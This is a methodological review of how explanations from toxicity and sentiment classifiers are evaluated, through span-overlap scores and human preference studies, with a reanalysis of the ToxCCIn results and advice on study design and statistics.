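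Ordinary BERT, trained only on post labels, did slightly worse on this set than logistic regression. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic posts, was 0.813, compared with 0.826, mainly because it flagged about a third of the non-toxic posts as toxic. BERT-MT scored 0.891.

Xiang and colleagues attribute BERT-MT's gain over ordinary BERT to the assumption behind taking the maximum. But BERT-MT also differs from ordinary BERT in its training labels and its error measure. They also trained BERT-SP, a version that takes the maximum but uses only span labels, and it scored 0.814. They trained no version that takes the maximum with post labels alone, so the gain could have come mostly from the extra labels.

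### The overlap test

For the overlap test, the researchers took 8,000 posts from the test data, half toxic and half not, and calculated character-level precision, recall and F1:

| Classifier | Trained on | Macro-F1 on posts | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Post labels | 0.826 | 0.111 | 0.195 | 0.120 |
| BERT-SP | Span labels | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.798 | 0.792 |
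| BERT-MT | Both | 0.891 | 0.837 | 0.785 | 0.784 |

Versions built on ELECTRA, a transformer similar to BERT, scored almost the same as their BERT counterparts.

BERT-MT was trained on the same kind of span labels used to score it, while the logistic regression was not. Other work suggests that this kind of training can raise overlap even when a separate method produces the highlights. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, a version of RoBERTa trained on human rationales matched people's marks better than ordinary RoBERTa, whether the attribution scores came from integrated gradients or SHAP. Xiang and colleagues didn't calculate a span score for ordinary BERT, so their results don't show how much of BERT-MT's lead came from the span labels.

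The researchers also used a poor method to turn the logistic regression's weights into a highlight. They counted every feature that raised the toxicity score, however slightly, as part of the explanation. Their training method shrinks weights but seldom makes them exactly zero, so many harmless words will have had slightly positive weights. If the model highlighted "idiot", "would", "trust", "clown" and "mayor" in the comment about the mayor, the highlight would include the gold span but have a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33.

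A cut-off makes a large difference. Benlahbib, Alami and Alami (2021), in *LISAC FSDM USMBA at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, used LIME to explain a logistic regression and highlighted only words with a score of at least 0.12. Their entry scored 58.88 in the competition, or 0.589 on the scale used here. This result is slightly inflated, because they chose the cut-off that worked best and say they added the test posts, labelled as toxic but without their spans, to the training data. Still, it is nearly five times the 0.120 that Xiang and colleagues report for the same type of classifier on different test posts.

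### Four thousand posts with nothing to highlight

The 4,000 non-toxic posts, half of the test, may matter even more. Xiang and colleagues treated them as having no toxic span. They say they followed the competition's measures but don't state how they handled empty spans. Under the all-or-nothing rule that Pavlopoulos and colleagues used for such posts, the logistic regression would have scored zero on any post where even one word had a slightly positive weight.

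If that rule applied, a program that never highlighted a word would have scored at least 0.5 on this test, four times as much as the logistic regression. The published averages also put limits on how the two classifiers did on the toxic half:

- The logistic regression's F1 on toxic posts was at most 0.24, which assumes it scored zero on every non-toxic post (the average of 0.24 and 0 is 0.12).
- BERT-MT's F1 on toxic posts was at least 0.568, which assumes it scored 1 on every non-toxic post (the average of 0.568 and 1 is 0.784).

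BERT-MT would therefore lead by at least 0.33 on the toxic posts, so the rule can't explain the whole difference. But in this extreme case, three quarters of the published gap of 0.664 would come from posts where the right answer was to highlight nothing. The actual results may be close to this case, because the non-toxic posts were easy, with toxicity ratings between 0 and 0.1, and BERT-MT probably left most of them blank. Its score of 0.784 is also well above the competition winner's 0.708, as we would expect if it got full marks on many posts by leaving them blank.

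The logistic regression's low recall is harder to explain. It averaged 0.195 over all posts, so it was at most 0.39 on the toxic half. A model that highlights every positively weighted word should do much better, since "stupid" and "idiot" make up so much of the answer key and surely had positive weights. One possible cause is that the researchers lost some matches when they reconstructed which characters each feature stood for, since the model worked with dictionary forms and word pairs. They acknowledge that this evaluation put the logistic regression at a disadvantage, but they attribute this to the model not being trained to label sequences of words.

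For a more even comparison there is a master's thesis from the same year. Sjöstedt (2021), in *Explaining the Predictions of Text Toxicity Classifiers*, trained five classifiers on post labels only, explained all of them with LIME and scored the highlights on toxic posts. For each post, the number of highlighted words was the one whose weights added up most closely to the classifier's predicted probability. Sjöstedt had noticed that longer highlights brought in words with tiny weights and created false positives. The results for the two relevant classifiers were:

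| Classifier | F1 for finding toxic posts | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.509 | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| BERT | 0.726 | 0.647 | 0.700 | 0.611 |

BERT classified text much better, but the overlap scores were nearly equal. BERT did better on a finer measure, the squared difference between a word's LIME weight and the share of annotators who had marked it (0.085 against 0.170, where lower is better). The thesis used ordinary BERT, so it doesn't show how BERT-MT would have done under the same conditions. But its results cast doubt on whether a logistic regression's highlights are nearly as bad as the score of 0.120 suggests.

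### Asking people to choose

For the preference study, Xiang and colleagues selected 400 toxic posts from their Civil Comments test data and 237 offensive posts from the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), a collection of social media posts they hadn't used for training. They chose BERT-MT from their two multi-task models because they thought its explanations looked better than ELECTRA's.

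For each post, the annotators saw the three words that each classifier had scored highest. The researchers hid the models' names and order. They also put the words into the same form, because BERT's word fragments and the logistic regression's dictionary forms would have revealed which model was which. The annotators, apparently two people, judged whether the post was toxic and picked the better explanation, or neither. They agreed in 78% of cases. The analysis covers only posts on which they agreed and leaves out 22 that both considered non-toxic.

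| Preferred explanation | Civil Comments | OLID | Both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-MT | 59.4% | 41.6% | 53.7% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| No preference | 14.2% | 39.6% | 22.3% |

When the annotators had a preference, they chose BERT-MT 69% of the time on both datasets (calculated from the table as 59.4 out of 85.9, and 41.6 out of 60.4 on OLID). Its share of all judgements is lower on OLID, where the posts were unfamiliar, because more of the judgements there were ties.

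The new format also removed the logistic regression's biggest handicap, because with exactly three words highlighted per post, a long tail of slightly positive words could no longer count against it. The researchers therefore changed both the highlights and how they were judged, so the narrower margin doesn't show that people are more lenient than the overlap formula. They could have separated the two changes by calculating overlap for the same three-word highlights, at least on the Civil Comments posts with gold spans. That would also have shown whether people usually chose the model with the better overlap on a given post.

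A three-word explanation doesn't match how either model computes its score. BERT-MT's output is the score of its top word, so the other two words don't affect it as long as they score lower. The logistic regression adds up all its features, so its top three may account for only part of the sum.

### The counts behind the percentages

The paper gives percentages but not the number of posts behind them. For the combined column to be a weighted average of the other two, about 68% of the retained posts must have come from Civil Comments, compared with 63% of those sampled. The analysis must therefore have lost a larger share of the OLID posts.

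One set of whole numbers reproduces all nine percentages:

| Preferred explanation | Civil Comments | OLID | Both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-MT | 193 | 64 | 257 |
| Logistic regression | 86 | 29 | 115 |
| No preference | 46 | 61 | 107 |
| Total | 325 | 154 | 479 |

These figures are reconstructed, not published, but they help clarify what the 78% agreement refers to. The paper doesn't say whether it is the toxicity judgement, the choice of explanation or both. The total of 479 is 78% of 615, the number of posts left after removing the 22 non-toxic ones. Taking 78% of all 637 posts and then removing 22 would leave about 475, which doesn't quite fit. So the 78% probably describes agreement about explanations, on posts that at least one annotator considered toxic. If the annotators used the three answers in roughly the proportions of the published table, this corresponds to a kappa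 of about 0.64, close to the 0.61 that the competition's organisers first measured for marking spans.

On this reading, the annotators disagreed about 136 of the 615 posts. Both preferred BERT-MT on 42% of the posts, both preferred the logistic regression on 19%, and both saw no difference on 17%. Xiang and colleagues write that annotators preferred BERT-MT on more than half of the samples, but this is true only among the posts where the two annotators agreed.

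ToxCCIn reports no significance test. With the reconstructed counts, BERT-MT won 257 of 372 decided posts, and a 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 64% to 74%. Its lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of posts, even on OLID alone, where it won 64 of 93. But this calculation treats the two annotators as fixed. If both happened to prefer short, blunt insults as explanations, adding more posts would not correct for that preference.

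### What the winning explanations looked like

When annotators preferred BERT-MT, it had usually used context to pick out the toxic words more accurately. The logistic regression tended to pick words that are common in toxic posts, including words for groups of people, even where they were harmless. The researchers illustrate this with a post about a "redneck" follower and making America "white again".

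The ToxCCIn study also credits BERT-MT with recognising insults that users have altered to get past filters, because its word fragments preserve the offensive part. The evidence is mixed. The study lists altered insults such as "I.d.i.o.t.s" among the main sources of posts the model missed, and a post with "a-hole" is one of its examples of both models doing badly.

The logistic regression won when a post contained several insults and BERT-MT missed some of them. One post called a man a liar, a coward and a clown. The logistic regression picked out "coward" and "clown", while BERT-MT classed both as non-toxic. A model trained on single-word gold spans would be expected to miss some insults, since its score for the post would be the same with one insult as with three. Such a model also suits a three-word format poorly, because its training pushes scores towards 0 or 1. If it scores only one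 word as toxic, it must fill the other two places with words it scores as harmless.

Xiang and colleagues attribute these wins to the logistic regression's "higher recall", but in their overlap results its recall was 0.195 and BERT-MT's was 0.785. Either the wins were exceptions or the overlap test understated how many toxic words the logistic regression found. The second explanation is plausible because the logistic regression's features are difficult to convert back into text.

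Ties occurred both when the two models did badly, as on indirectly toxic posts such as "wow you're un-smart", and when they did well, as on posts with an obvious slur. The "no preference" answer doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the 39.6% tie rate on OLID could mean that its posts were too subtle for both models or so blunt that both found the right words.

### False alarms and missed posts

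Xiang and colleagues introduce their method partly with appeals in mind. Users have a good case for appeal when their post was harmless, but the preference study contains almost no such posts. All 637 had been labelled toxic or offensive, and the researchers removed the 22 that both of their own annotators judged harmless. On the classification test, BERT-MT wrongly flagged 12% of non-toxic posts and the logistic regression 17%. Nobody compared the explanations for those errors, although the "brown" sentence shows how informative such explanations can be.

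The study also didn't require the classifiers to have flagged the posts it used. On the same test, the logistic regression missed 18% of toxic posts and BERT-MT missed 10%. If the 400 Civil Comments posts were typical, the logistic regression had classified about 70 of them as harmless and BERT-MT about 40. For those posts, the annotators were comparing supposed reasons for a toxic classification, but at least one set was the highest-scoring words from a model that had classified the post as harmless.

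This makes it difficult to separate the quality of the explanations from the accuracy of the classifiers. BERT-MT had a macro-F1 of 0.891, against 0.826 for the logistic regression, and a model that is better at recognising toxic posts will probably rank more suitable words at the top of its list, even if its explanations are no more faithful. On OLID, BERT-MT's macro-F1 was 0.77, but the difference in accuracy is unknown because the paper gives no figure for the logistic regression. The researchers had both models' predictions and could have repeated the analysis on posts that both had flagged. That would have removed the clearest effect of accuracy, though not BERT-MT's advantage from having trained on the words that people mark.

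## Design choices when people compare explanations from different classifiers

People in the ToxCCIn study may have preferred BERT-MT's explanations partly because BERT-MT was the more accurate classifier. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019), an earlier preference study, came closer to ruling out an effect of accuracy by comparing two film-review classifiers with nearly the same design and accuracy. It also tested the less preferred classifier's explanations against random highlights.

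### Two film-review classifiers with one difference

Both classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which look for patterns in short runs of words. Each one turns every sentence of a review into a vector, gives the sentence a weight, and adds up the weighted vectors to decide whether the review is positive or negative. AT-CNN uses ordinary attention weights, learned from the reviews' labels alone. RA-CNN also learns from sentences that people marked as rationales, and its weight for a sentence is the estimated probability that the sentence is a rationale. Strout and colleagues kept everything else the same so that they could attribute any difference between the explanations to the human rationales.

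The researchers trained both models on 1,800 reviews. The reviews averaged 32 sentences, about 8 of them marked. On 200 other reviews, AT-CNN was right 88.5% of the time and RA-CNN 90.0%. Accuracy varied between training runs, so the researchers used the best run of each model. People therefore judged only one trained copy of each design, and another copy might have highlighted different sentences.

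An explanation consisted of the three sentences with the largest weights. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a review's classification and two copies of the review in random order. They chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the classification, or answered "equal". The study used only the 166 reviews that both models classified correctly. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed a check question, and a result counted once two of the remaining workers agreed. Three workers were enough for more than 90% of the reviews, and the others needed a fourth.

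RA-CNN won on 43.47% of the reviews and AT-CNN on 20.48%, and they tied on 36.14%. These figures add up to slightly more than 100%. The counts that fit best are 72, 34 and 60, which would make the first figure 43.37%. With those counts, RA-CNN won 68% of the reviews that had a winner. The main text reports no significance test, but if the two were equally good, a lead this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

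The paper's examples suggest why RA-CNN won. For a positive review, its top sentence was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while AT-CNN's was a plot detail about the limits of New York society. RA-CNN was trained on sentences that people had picked, an advantage that BERT-MT also had in the ToxCCIn study.

### What random sentences add

After seeing these results, Strout and colleagues also compared AT-CNN's sentences with three sentences picked at random from the same review. People preferred AT-CNN's sentences on 57.23% of the reviews and the random sentences on 15.66%, and rated the two equal on 27.12%.

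The first comparison showed only that people preferred one classifier's explanations to the other's, and both sets could have been poor. The control showed that even the less preferred classifier's highlights were more useful than random ones.

It also shows how low that standard is, since random sentences did at least as well as AT-CNN's on 43% of the reviews. If the test reviews resembled the training reviews, with about 8 marked sentences out of 32, then 59% of random three-sentence selections would include at least one sentence that annotators would have marked. Film reviews are full of opinions, so a random sentence often looks like a reasonable explanation.

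Random words would be a weaker control for a toxicity classifier, because most gold spans in the SemEval competition are single insults. A list of common insults would be harder to beat and more informative, since a word list scored well on overlap without explaining any classifier. If people liked the list's highlights as much as the classifier's, their preference for one classifier over another might show only which one found insults better. The ToxCCIn study compared its two classifiers only with each other.

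### Deciding what to compare

Someone designing a preference study must first decide what differs between the two explanations. One option is to apply the same explanation method to two classifiers. Chen and Ji (2019), in *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, used LIME to pick keywords from two versions of a CNN. They had trained one version on extra texts with the sentiment words removed, to teach it to rely on those words. The two versions' accuracy was within about one percentage point, so differences in the keywords reflect what the classifiers had learned, apart from some randomness in LIME.

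Another option is to apply two explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, to one classifier. Differences in accuracy then can't affect the result, but the result may not hold for other classifiers. Strout and colleagues, like Xiang and colleagues, instead compared whole systems, each with its own classifier and its own way of scoring sentences or words. This suits a platform that has to choose between two finished systems, but it can't show whether the better system did well because of its classifier or its explanation method.

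In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) controlled accuracy unusually well. They used tabular data, not text, to predict which customers would leave a phone company and which patients smoked. For each task they trained two random forests on five features each. One used the most informative features, and the other used informative features that people had also rated as easy to understand. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Both models' explanations came from SHAP and followed the same sentence template, so accuracy and wording can explain little of the preference people showed.

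### Correct predictions only, or errors too

If one classifier is right about a post and the other is wrong, their explanations support opposite labels. Judges who can see which label is right will tend to prefer the explanation that supports it, so the study measures the classifiers' accuracy again. Restricting the study to posts that both classifiers got right prevents this.

The restriction also removes the posts for which explanations matter most to a developer or to a user appealing a decision. Strout and colleagues left out 34 of their 200 reviews but did examine those that both models had misclassified. RA-CNN tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while AT-CNN highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. There were too few of these reviews to draw a firm conclusion. A judge asked which sentences best support the classification would favour RA-CNN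 here, although AT-CNN's highlights would be more likely to alert a reader to the mistake.

Chen and Ji included wrong predictions and gave their judges a rule for rating the explanations. Keywords for a correct prediction had to express the same sentiment as the prediction. For a wrong prediction, keywords that expressed no sentiment also counted as a good explanation, because Chen and Ji reasoned that they showed why the model had failed. This rule is debatable, since a method that returned only "a", "the" and "of" would get credit for every wrong prediction.

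A better plan for toxicity would be to sample posts that both classifiers got right, posts that only one got right and posts that both got wrong, and to report the results for each group separately. The last two groups should include many harmless posts that a classifier flagged.

### Length, format and the predicted label

Longer highlights have room for more insults, so most studies fix the length. This introduces a smaller bias against classifiers that rely on a single word, which may have put BERT-MT at a disadvantage. Counting in sentences fixes the length only loosely. Strout and colleagues highlighted three sentences per model, and one of AT-CNN's in their examples has more than forty words. A designer could instead let each classifier highlight as many words as it needs, up to a limit, and then check whether the longer highlight usually won.

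Differences in format can outweigh other differences between explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people six product reviews, each with two explanations of why it was fake or genuine. One explanation highlighted words in the review, and the other was a short account written by ChatGPT, with prompts based on interviews about how people spot fake reviews. Participants on average preferred the written account, rating it 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written account much better).

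The prompt told ChatGPT to decide for itself whether the review was fake, while the highlights came from a different model. The explanations therefore differed in format, length and the system they described, so this large preference doesn't show that prose explains a classifier better. Naveed and colleagues did not test faithfulness, and they limit their conclusion to fake reviews, which use much the same words as genuine ones. They expect highlights to work better where particular words indicate the class, such as in hate speech.

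To test format alone, a designer has to keep the content the same. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, did this for a classifier of nodes in a network, such as papers linked by citations. They showed each explanation as text and as a drawing of part of the network, and participants chose the text in 200 of 300 comparisons.

Judges may also need to see the predicted label. Without it, someone who considers a post harmless can't tell whether the highlighted words are supposed to show that it is toxic or that it isn't. But judges who see the label may accept it and look only for words that fit. One remedy is to ask judges for their own verdict on the post before revealing the classifier's.

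### The exact question

Judges who are asked "Which explanation is better?" must decide for themselves what a good explanation should do. Strout and colleagues asked which highlights best supported the classification, a question about justification. Rossberg and colleagues asked which explanation people understood better. Sun distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, meaning whether it helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. A moderator could reasonably find one highlight more convincing and another more useful.

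People's ratings of different qualities of an explanation can be highly correlated. Naveed and colleagues asked about six qualities, including understandability, satisfaction, trust and mental effort. Satisfaction correlated with understandability at 0.99, and trust correlated with help with decisions at 0.96. Only mental effort correlated weakly with the others, at 0.21 to 0.35. Most of the questions evidently measured one general impression, so a designer would learn more from a single precise question and a task that tests whether the explanation helps.

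Detailed instructions clarify the question but can push judges towards the answer the researchers want. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, withheld further guidance to avoid this bias, even though some participants had asked for it.

### Hidden names and random order

Judges who know that one explanation comes from a new neural network, or from a person, may favour it for that reason. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) compared engineers' explanations of the Spotify app with ChatGPT's. They concealed the origin of each text and randomised the order. Judges could still infer a hidden source from the text itself, so Xiang and colleagues also put the words from both classifiers into the same form.

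The answer buttons should also have neutral labels. In the fake-review study, the scale ran from "Much better Language-based" to "Much better Word-highlighting". Participants could already tell the two types of explanation apart, but these labels invite them to vote for the type they generally prefer. Labelling the buttons "left" and "right" would keep attention on the two examples.

Randomising which classifier's explanation appears on the left prevents judges who always choose that side from favouring either classifier. These judges still pull the overall result towards a draw, because they choose each classifier about half the time. Showing some pairs twice, with the sides swapped, would identify them.

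### A way to say "equal"

Without a tie option, judges who see no difference have to guess, which also moves the result closer to an even split. Rossberg and colleagues and Armgaan and colleagues both made judges choose. A tie option removes the need to guess, but tired or careless judges can select it to avoid comparing the explanations.

Judges need a way to record a tie because two classifiers sometimes give the same explanation. The two film-review models highlighted the same three sentences in 1.2% of the reviews. In another 22.2% they shared two, so the judges were comparing only one sentence from each model. A single "equal" button, like the one in the ToxCCIn study, doesn't show whether both explanations were good or both were bad. Separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons would avoid this.

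### Side by side, or one at a time

Rossberg and colleagues tested this choice directly by randomly assigning people to one of two procedures. In one, 59 people rated explanations separately on a ten-item scale with totals from 10 to 50. In the other, 60 people saw pairs and chose the explanation they understood better. The explanations with easier features did better under both procedures, but only the paired comparison gave a clear result:

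| Task | Advantage in separate ratings | p-value | Preferred side by side | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving | 1.03 points | 0.171 | 62% | 0.002 |
| Smoking | 0.08 points | 0.851 | 67% | below 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Separate ratings are less sensitive than paired choices because some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. These personal differences made up 55% of the variation in ratings on the first task and 80% on the second, after accounting for the type of explanation. A paired choice cancels them out because each person judges both explanations by the same standard.

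A drawback of sensitivity is that a small difference can produce a lopsided vote. On the smoking task, people chose the explanation with easier features 200 times out of 300, although the group that gave ratings scored the two explanations less than a tenth of a point apart. A preference share shows how often people favour one explanation, not how much better they think it is. The two groups also answered different questions, since the rating scale covered more than understanding.

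Side-by-side comparison can also be unfair. La Rosa and Gilpin evaluated labels for what single neurons in an image classifier respond to. One method took its concepts from photographs of everyday scenes, even when the classifier's task was to recognise bird species, so it produced labels such as "pool table" and "car". If people had ranked these against other labels while looking at pictures of birds, the method would have lost almost automatically, so La Rosa and Gilpin had people rate each label alone.

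That decision helped a different method, which labelled everything "bird". Participants scored how well a label's level of detail matched the pictures, and "bird" averaged 3.22 out of 5, close to the 3.27 for the researchers' more specific labels. People who had not seen a more specific label had little reason to mark "bird" down. The scale also measured how many of the concepts in a label fitted, from none to all. A label with one concept can only fit completely or not at all, and participants tended to choose the more generous answer.

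Judges can normally compare explanations from two toxicity classifiers side by side, because both explain the same post. The exception would be a classifier that also reads the earlier conversation, because its explanation might look out of place to judges who saw only the post.

A study can also ask people both to score explanations and to choose between them. Chen and Ji had seven graduate students score each set of keywords and then choose the better set. They report only the scores, which rose from 0.85 to 0.92 on one dataset and from 0.84 to 0.90 on the other.

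### Who judges, and how many

Researchers can spend the same number of judgements on many posts or on many people, and studies have made very different choices:

| Study | Items | People judging each item |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 637 | apparently 2 |
| Strout and colleagues | 166 | 3 or 4 |
| Obaidi and colleagues | 58 | 14 |
| Rossberg and colleagues | 20 | about 30 |
| Naveed and colleagues | 6 | 166 |
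| Armgaan and colleagues | 5 | 60 |

A toxicity study needs a reasonable number of both judges and posts, because posts vary widely and so do people's ideas of what is offensive. Having many of one doesn't make up for having too few of the other, since one person's taste can decide the result when there are only two judges, and an unlucky selection can decide it when there are only five or six posts.

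The judges should also resemble the people who will use the explanations. Obaidi and colleagues recruited 14 people through social networks, friends and family, which is reasonable for a music app. For a toxicity classifier, suitable judges could include moderators, who know the platform's rules, and members of the groups that posts attack, who may notice insinuations that others miss. Reporting a single percentage for both groups combined could hide opposite preferences.

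Online workers are cheap to hire, but some answer without reading. Naveed and colleagues put an attention check in every round and set a minimum of two minutes per round. They excluded 26 of 192 people for failing a check. La Rosa and Gilpin removed three people who finished in less than 10 minutes; the median time was about 30 minutes.

An attention-check question should have an answer that no attentive person would dispute. For example, researchers could ask whether "idiot" or "the" better explains why a comment was classified as an insult. A question about a reclaimed slur or a sarcastic remark would be unsuitable because it would also exclude attentive people who disagree with the researchers.

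To check whether participants would choose text regardless of content, Armgaan and colleagues picked one explanation whose drawing was small and simple. Participants preferred the text by only 36 to 24. This is weak evidence that participants judged carefully, however, because the result was similar, 38 to 22, in another comparison that the researchers had not chosen for this purpose.

### What to do when judges disagree

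Xiang and colleagues analysed only the posts on which their annotators agreed. Strout and colleagues added judges until two gave the same answer. Both rules give each item a single result but can make a preference look stronger than it is.

Suppose that on every item, each judge independently chooses explanation A with a probability of 60% and explanation B with a probability of 40%. If we count every vote, A gets 60%. If we have two judges and keep only the items on which they agree, A's share is

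$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = \frac{0.36}{0.52} \approx 69\%$$

With the majority vote of three judges, it is 65%. The judges' opinions are the same in all three cases.

Dropping the items on which judges disagree can even reverse a result. Suppose two judges see 160 items and agree on 100 of them, with 50 wins for A, 25 for B and 25 ties. A has twice as many wins as B on these items. If one judge chose B and the other called it a tie on each of the other 60, counting every vote would give B 110 (two for each of its 25 wins, plus 60) and A only 100. If the judges had instead split between A and B on all 60, A would lead by 160 votes to 110.

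The same test on the counts reconstructed for the ToxCCIn study shows that BERT-MT's lead doesn't depend on the dropped posts, although the size of the lead does. Even if all 136 disagreements had been between the logistic regression and a tie, BERT-MT would still have 58% of the votes cast for either model.

Obaidi and colleagues published enough detail to compare counting votes with counting items. The engineers' explanations got 447 votes (55%) and ChatGPT's got 365. Of the 27 items with a clear majority, the engineers won 18 (67%) and ChatGPT won 9. The other 31 items had no clear majority. Agreement among the judges was slight, with a kappa of 0.16 (Fleiss' version, for more than two judges). Both percentages are correct, but a reader who saw only the 67% would miss how divided people were.

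### Testing a preference share

Take the 100 items on which the two judges agreed, with 50 for A, 25 for B and 25 ties. Whether A's lead could be due to chance depends partly on the treatment of ties:

| Treatment of ties | Share for A | p-value against an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50 of 75 (67%) | 0.005 |
| Give half to each side | 62.5 of 100 (63%) | about 0.01 |
| Count them against A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1 |

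The usual choice is the sign test, which leaves ties out. It asks how often 75 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least as unevenly as 50 to 25:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=50}^{75} \binom{75}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{75} \approx 0.005$$

This is the right test for whether people who have a preference favour A. The 95% confidence interval for the share who favour A runs from about 55% to 76%. Counting ties against A instead tests whether A wins on more than half of all items.

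There is no reason to expect judges who see no difference to choose the tie button only a third of the time, so having three possible answers doesn't justify comparing A's 50% with one third.

The sign test excludes ties, so its result doesn't reflect how common they are. If A won 500 items, B won 250 and 9,250 were ties, A would still have 67% of the decided items, with a far smaller p-value, even though people saw no difference on 92.5% of all items. A report should therefore give all three counts.

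The coin-toss calculation also assumes that every answer is independent, which is false when one person gives several. Someone who likes short explanations will tend to choose them every time. In the study by Rossberg and colleagues, people chose the explanation with easier features 185 times out of 300 on the task about phone customers. Treating these as 300 separate coin tosses gives a p-value below 0.0001. The researchers instead used a mixed-effects model, which allows for each person's own preferences, and got 0.002. This is still significant, but a weaker result might not have been after the same adjustment.

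A simple alternative to such a model is to count people instead of answers. Each of the 60 participants in the study by Armgaan and colleagues made five choices, so nobody could be evenly split. Of these participants, 45 chose text more often and 15 chose the drawing more often, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance. The study's tests of single comparisons are less convincing because they were one-sided, so they checked only for a preference for text. The comparison that split 38 to 22 had a p-value of 0.026, which would have been just above the conventional limit of 0.05 in a two-sided test.

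Naveed and colleagues treated 996 answers from 166 people as independent. This hardly matters, because the preference was so large that it would be far beyond chance even if each person had given the same answer six times, leaving only 166 independent answers. A more serious limit is that the study used only six reviews, so statistical significance across people doesn't show that the result would hold for other reviews.

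The study of Spotify explanations illustrates the same problem. Its 812 votes gave a p-value of 0.004. If we instead count each item with a clear majority as one result, the split is 18 to 9 and the p-value is about 0.12. When a platform is choosing between two toxicity classifiers, variation between items matters at least as much as variation between people, because the chosen classifier will have to explain new posts. The analysis should allow for both.

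### Language models as judges

A language model could judge thousands of pairs of explanations for less than the cost of hiring a few careful people, and it could apply the same instructions to every pair. Its votes would be predictions of what people prefer, so researchers would have to check them against votes from people.

Model judges may well differ from human ones. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, step-by-step reasoning usually led models to mark more words less precisely, so a model acting as a judge might also prefer longer highlights. Models can also be inconsistent when they assess explanations, as the tests of argument-based consistency showed for models from 2024. Current models may do much better, but they are worth testing for the same kinds of error.

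Presentation can also affect a language model's judgments. When models compare two chatbot answers, the order and length of the answers can affect the verdict. Researchers can easily check for order effects by submitting every pair twice with the positions swapped. A model that always chose the first explanation would then favor a different classifier after each swap. If each pair were submitted only once, in random order, the same model would choose each classifier about half the time, which researchers might mistake for evidence that the two classifiers were equally good. Researchers can count pairs on which the verdict changes as ties, as long as they report how many there were.

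Researchers could check the model's agreement with people by having several people judge a random sample of the pairs, then comparing the model's agreement with each person to the agreement among the people. A high agreement rate means little on its own, because a model that always chose the more popular classifier would agree with people most of the time. Where people hardly agree with one another, as in the study of Spotify explanations, the model has no stable human answer to match.

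A preference study should also measure disagreement among people. A single language model's output would hide that disagreement and might reflect the views of some groups better than others, as the highlights in the study by Jakobsen and colleagues did. Developers could reasonably use a language model to help discard weak explanation methods before a study, but researchers still need people's answers to support a claim about which explanations people prefer.

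## What a human preference measures

A well-run preference study can show which of two explanations people like better. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people cannot show which one describes its classifier more accurately, however careful the study.

### Why people can't judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person can't tell whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning without already knowing how the model reasons, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation. Everyone else can only judge whether the explanation looks reasonable, which is plausibility. Words that annotators mark in advance, called gold spans, have the same limitation because they reflect what people think the model *should* have used. Jacovi and Goldberg also want a test that works for wrong predictions. Gold spans are of little use for these, since an annotator who considers a post harmless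 has nothing to mark.

They offer five guidelines. Researchers should say which quality they are evaluating, and should test "inherently interpretable" models in the same way as any others. Under the other three, tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of explanations, human gold labels or users' performance. On this view, overlap and preference both measure plausibility. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* argues similarly that a language model whose accounts of people's choices seem plausible to readers deserves credit for producing rationales, but not for explaining the choices.

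The argument is hard to answer when judges see only a post and two highlights. It is weaker for people who already partly understand the model. A developer who has swapped words in and out of posts may know that "mayor" raises a classifier's toxicity score, without knowing what else does. That developer could reject a highlight that leaves out "mayor" and still need explanations for other posts. But the developer's experiments would justify the rejection, not the highlight's appearance.

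### Useful highlights that say nothing true

The guideline about users' performance is the most surprising, because an explanation that helps people make better decisions seems informative. Jacovi and Goldberg defend it with an imagined system that highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs, whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever the model is wrong.

Suppose a toxicity classifier is right about 80 of 100 posts. A moderator who always accepts its verdict is also right about 80. With the imagined system, the moderator notices that 20 of the verdicts rest on commas and full stops, finds this absurd and overrules them. These are the 20 wrong verdicts, and since there are only two possible verdicts, overruling them makes the moderator right about all 100 posts.

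Yet every highlight misrepresents what the classifier relied on. If the classifier flags "The mayor opened a library, and it looks great" because of the word "mayor", the system shades the comma. The moderator correctly rejects the flag, but a developer who believed the highlight would look for a fault in how the classifier handles commas. The moderator can use the highlights to judge whether a verdict is right, but only because bad verdicts come with silly-looking explanations.

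Nobody would build this system, because a program that could detect the classifier's errors could simply correct them. But a milder version could easily arise by accident. For example, a highlighter might shade the most insulting word in each post, regardless of what the classifier did. Posts with a blatant insult are easy to classify, so a convincing highlight would tend to accompany a correct flag. On a harmless post that the classifier had wrongly flagged, the highlighter could shade only a bland word, which would make the moderator suspicious. Moderators might well do better with these highlights, even though the highlighter uses no information from the classifier.

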